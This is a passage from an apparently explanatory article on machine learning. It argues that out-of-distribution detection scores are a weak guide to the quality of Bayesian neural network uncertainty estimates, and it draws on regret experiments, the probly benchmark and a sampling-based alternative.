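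The researchers tested each method's epistemic uncertainty on two tasks. They measured OOD detection by AUROC. For the regret task, they discarded the test images one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and tracked the average regret on the remaining images. They summarised the resulting curve as a number that is 0 for the best possible order and 1 for a random order.

They then ranked the methods on each task and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

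For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the near OOD set was CIFAR-100, and the far OOD sets were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and photographs of places. For each DCIC collection, the OOD images came from the other collections. For APPA-REAL, the near set consisted of drawings, dolls, statues and animals that a face detector had picked out as faces, and the far sets were general photographs.

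| Dataset | Regret and near OOD | Regret and far OOD | Regret, two training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| DCIC (median) | – | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

The last column compares two training runs with different random seeds. On CIFAR-10H, the regret and detection rankings hardly changed between runs, so random variation in training can't explain the low correlations. The near and far detection rankings also agreed closely (0.92). OOD detection therefore measures something stable about these methods, but on CIFAR-10H it is only weakly related to regret. The DCIC median leaves out three collections on which the regret ranking was unstable. In the other five, the correlation ranged from −0.05 to 0.52.

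The table shows how much the rankings differ on CIFAR-10H. It gives each method's result and, in brackets, its rank among the 14 methods. Lower regret is better.

| Method | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Regret task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.929 (2) | 0.478 (8) |
| DDU | 0.899 (2) | 0.935 (1) | 0.438 (5) |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.872 (4) | 0.907 (3) | 0.476 (7) |
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.891 (6) | 0.153 (1) |
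| PostNet | 0.837 (6) | 0.888 (7) | 0.576 (13) |
| Mean-field | 0.831 (9) | 0.816 (13) | 0.375 (4) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.836 (12) | 0.246 (2) |
| NatPN | 0.256 (14) | 0.219 (14) | 1.858 (14) |

Someone who chose a posterior approximation by AUROC would reject SWAG and mean-field inference, even though both were better than the ensemble at finding images with high regret.

A method can rank well on regret and still make poor predictions, because the task measures only how well its uncertainty orders its own errors. The evidential network made large errors but was good at identifying them, so it ranked first even though its unadjusted regret was the highest of all 14 methods, at 0.81 compared with 0.11 for SWAG. Ranking the methods by unadjusted regret still doesn't support the usual inference from good detection to a good posterior, since its correlation with detection was only 0.14 for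 near images and 0.10 for far ones.

If we treat the 14 methods as a sample of all possible methods, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65. The correlations also depend on the loss. On CIFAR-10H, they were between 0.22 and 0.53 with losses other than log loss. On APPA-REAL, the correlations of 0.64 and 0.47 are high enough that a good detection score is some evidence of a good regret score.

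Paplhám and colleagues list further limitations. Human labels are only a stand-in for the true probabilities, and the researchers used one architecture per dataset and three to five training runs. Their regret also includes errors that occur because the network can't represent the right answer or training didn't find it. A posterior over the weights need not reflect such errors.

Another limitation is that the experiments measured regret only on ordinary test images, because nobody can say what the correct class probabilities are for a house number shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. OOD detection could still be a useful test of the posterior away from the training data, where regret can't be measured. The experiments can't rule this out, but they do show that a method's detection score is a poor guide to its epistemic uncertainty on the images it was built to classify.

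The experiments on faces also show that a detector can score well without a posterior. Paplhám and colleagues measured only the length of the feature vectors that all 14 methods used on APPA-REAL, and treated inputs with short vectors as unfamiliar. This gave an AUROC of 0.903 for ImageNet photographs and 0.917 for photographs of places, but only 0.538 for the near set of drawings, dolls and animals.

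The 14 methods were not much better on that near set, with AUROCs between 0.480 and 0.675. A simple classifier trained on the same features to separate the two sets scored 0.983, so the features contained enough information for detection. But the same kind of classifier also separated APPA-REAL from ordinary faces taken from the source of the near set, with an AUROC of 0.936. Two datasets can therefore differ partly in the style of their photographs, and that difference can raise a detector's score.

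*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) had reached a similar conclusion about monitors, which are programs meant to detect inputs that a network can't handle. Its experiments compared detecting OOD inputs with detecting inputs on which the network makes mistakes. Very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and they did not show which monitor was best at catching errors.

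### Why benchmarks keep the test

The *probly* benchmark, from November 2026, still includes OOD detection among its three standard tasks, along with active learning and selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer when it is uncertain. Paplhám and Hüllermeier worked on both this benchmark and the study of regret, so researchers can evidently use the OOD test while doubting the usual inference from it. *probly* evaluates uncertainty separately for each use instead of treating its quality as a single property.

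OOD detection is also practical because it needs only a second set of images, whereas few datasets have repeated human labels. And it can reveal differences that other tests miss. For networks trained on ImageNet, *probly* reports that a single ordinary network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting photographs of textures, plants and animals.

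*probly* does make the disputed inference from detection scores to the quality of uncertainty estimates in one case. Evidential networks and PostNet were among the worst detectors on ImageNet, and the paper presents this as further evidence that such methods may not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. In the CIFAR-10H experiments, however, the two methods had almost the same AUROC, but the evidential network was best at the regret task and PostNet was second to last. The conclusion may still be right for ImageNet, where both methods also did worse than the ordinary network at selective prediction. That result is better evidence than the detection scores because it concerns errors the networks made.

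The best argument for keeping the test is that it can expose a gross fault, as it did with NatPN, the one method that failed badly here. NatPN's AUROC of 0.219 on the far sets means that in more than three quarters of pairs, it was less uncertain about the unfamiliar image than about the familiar one. It was also much worse than random order at the regret task, so its low detection score was a sign of a more general problem. But the test was no help in ranking the other 13 methods. Among them, the correlations on CIFAR-10H between regret and detection are about −0.03 for near images and −0.20 for far ones.

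### Sampling where the model is certain

D'Angelo and Henning suggest reversing the test by drawing inputs about which the model is certain and checking whether they resemble the training data, rather than choosing unfamiliar inputs and checking whether the model is uncertain about them. They treat the posterior standard deviation as an energy, so inputs with a lower standard deviation are more likely to be drawn. On two-dimensional data, they used rejection sampling, which proposes random points and keeps a point more often when the model is more certain about it. They compared the samples with the training data visually, but for more complicated data a statistical measure of the discrepancy between the two could be used instead.

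This check doesn't require anyone to guess which unfamiliar inputs will cause problems. In the straight-line model, the sampler would produce many inputs close to 0, where there was no training data. A benchmark with all its OOD inputs at 10 would give the same posterior a perfect score.

The method is harder to use in high dimensions. Suppose the standard deviation σ is 0.1 near the training data and 1 everywhere else, and the sampler weights each input by exp(−σ/T). With T = 0.1, a familiar input gets about 8,100 times the weight of an unfamiliar one. But if the familiar region fills only a millionth of the space, more than 99% of the samples will still be unfamiliar, even though the posterior separates the two regions perfectly. With T = 0.05, more than 98% of them will be familiar. The result therefore depends on T, which the modeller chooses and which has nothing to do with the posterior.

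D'Angelo and Henning acknowledge that their approach relies on uncertainty being low only for in-distribution inputs, which is generally not true of BNNs. Their approach checks whether uncertainty follows the input distribution, not whether the posterior is correct. The straight-line posterior fails this check at 0, although its certainty there is justified if the model is correct.

### What a high or low score supports

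A high AUROC is good evidence that a particular score separates two particular sets of inputs. This is useful to someone who expects inputs like those in the benchmark. For example, a hospital that wants to catch photographs uploaded in place of X-rays can test a detector on such photographs, and it doesn't matter whether the detector's score comes from a posterior.

To use the AUROC as evidence about an approximation, researchers need to know how the exact posterior would score with the same network and prior. In the large HMC study, the near-exact posterior had an AUROC of 0.881 on house numbers. A method that scored 0.97 with the same network and prior would be a better detector than HMC, but probably a worse approximation of the posterior's uncertainty. A score close to 0.881 would be better evidence of a good approximation, though two methods can have the same AUROC and still disagree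 about individual images.

A low score is a reason to look for a fault, especially when the unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data as much as house numbers differ from animals. The cause may be a poor approximation, an unsuitable prior or features that discard the difference. The posterior may also have no fault, if the model is certain about the unfamiliar inputs and labels them correctly. When those inputs have valid labels, this can be tested by measuring the model's accuracy on them.

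Repeated human labels allow a more direct test of the uncertainty itself. For methods that output a set of plausible class probabilities, *probly* checks whether the set contains the distribution of the annotators' labels. A method could pass by making the set very large, so the benchmark also measures set size. For example, if 45 of 50 people call an image a cat, a set that allows any cat probability from 0.85 to 0.95 and one that allows any from 0 to 1 both contain the observed 0.9, but only the first is informative. The methods whose sets contained the annotators' distribution more often also had larger sets.
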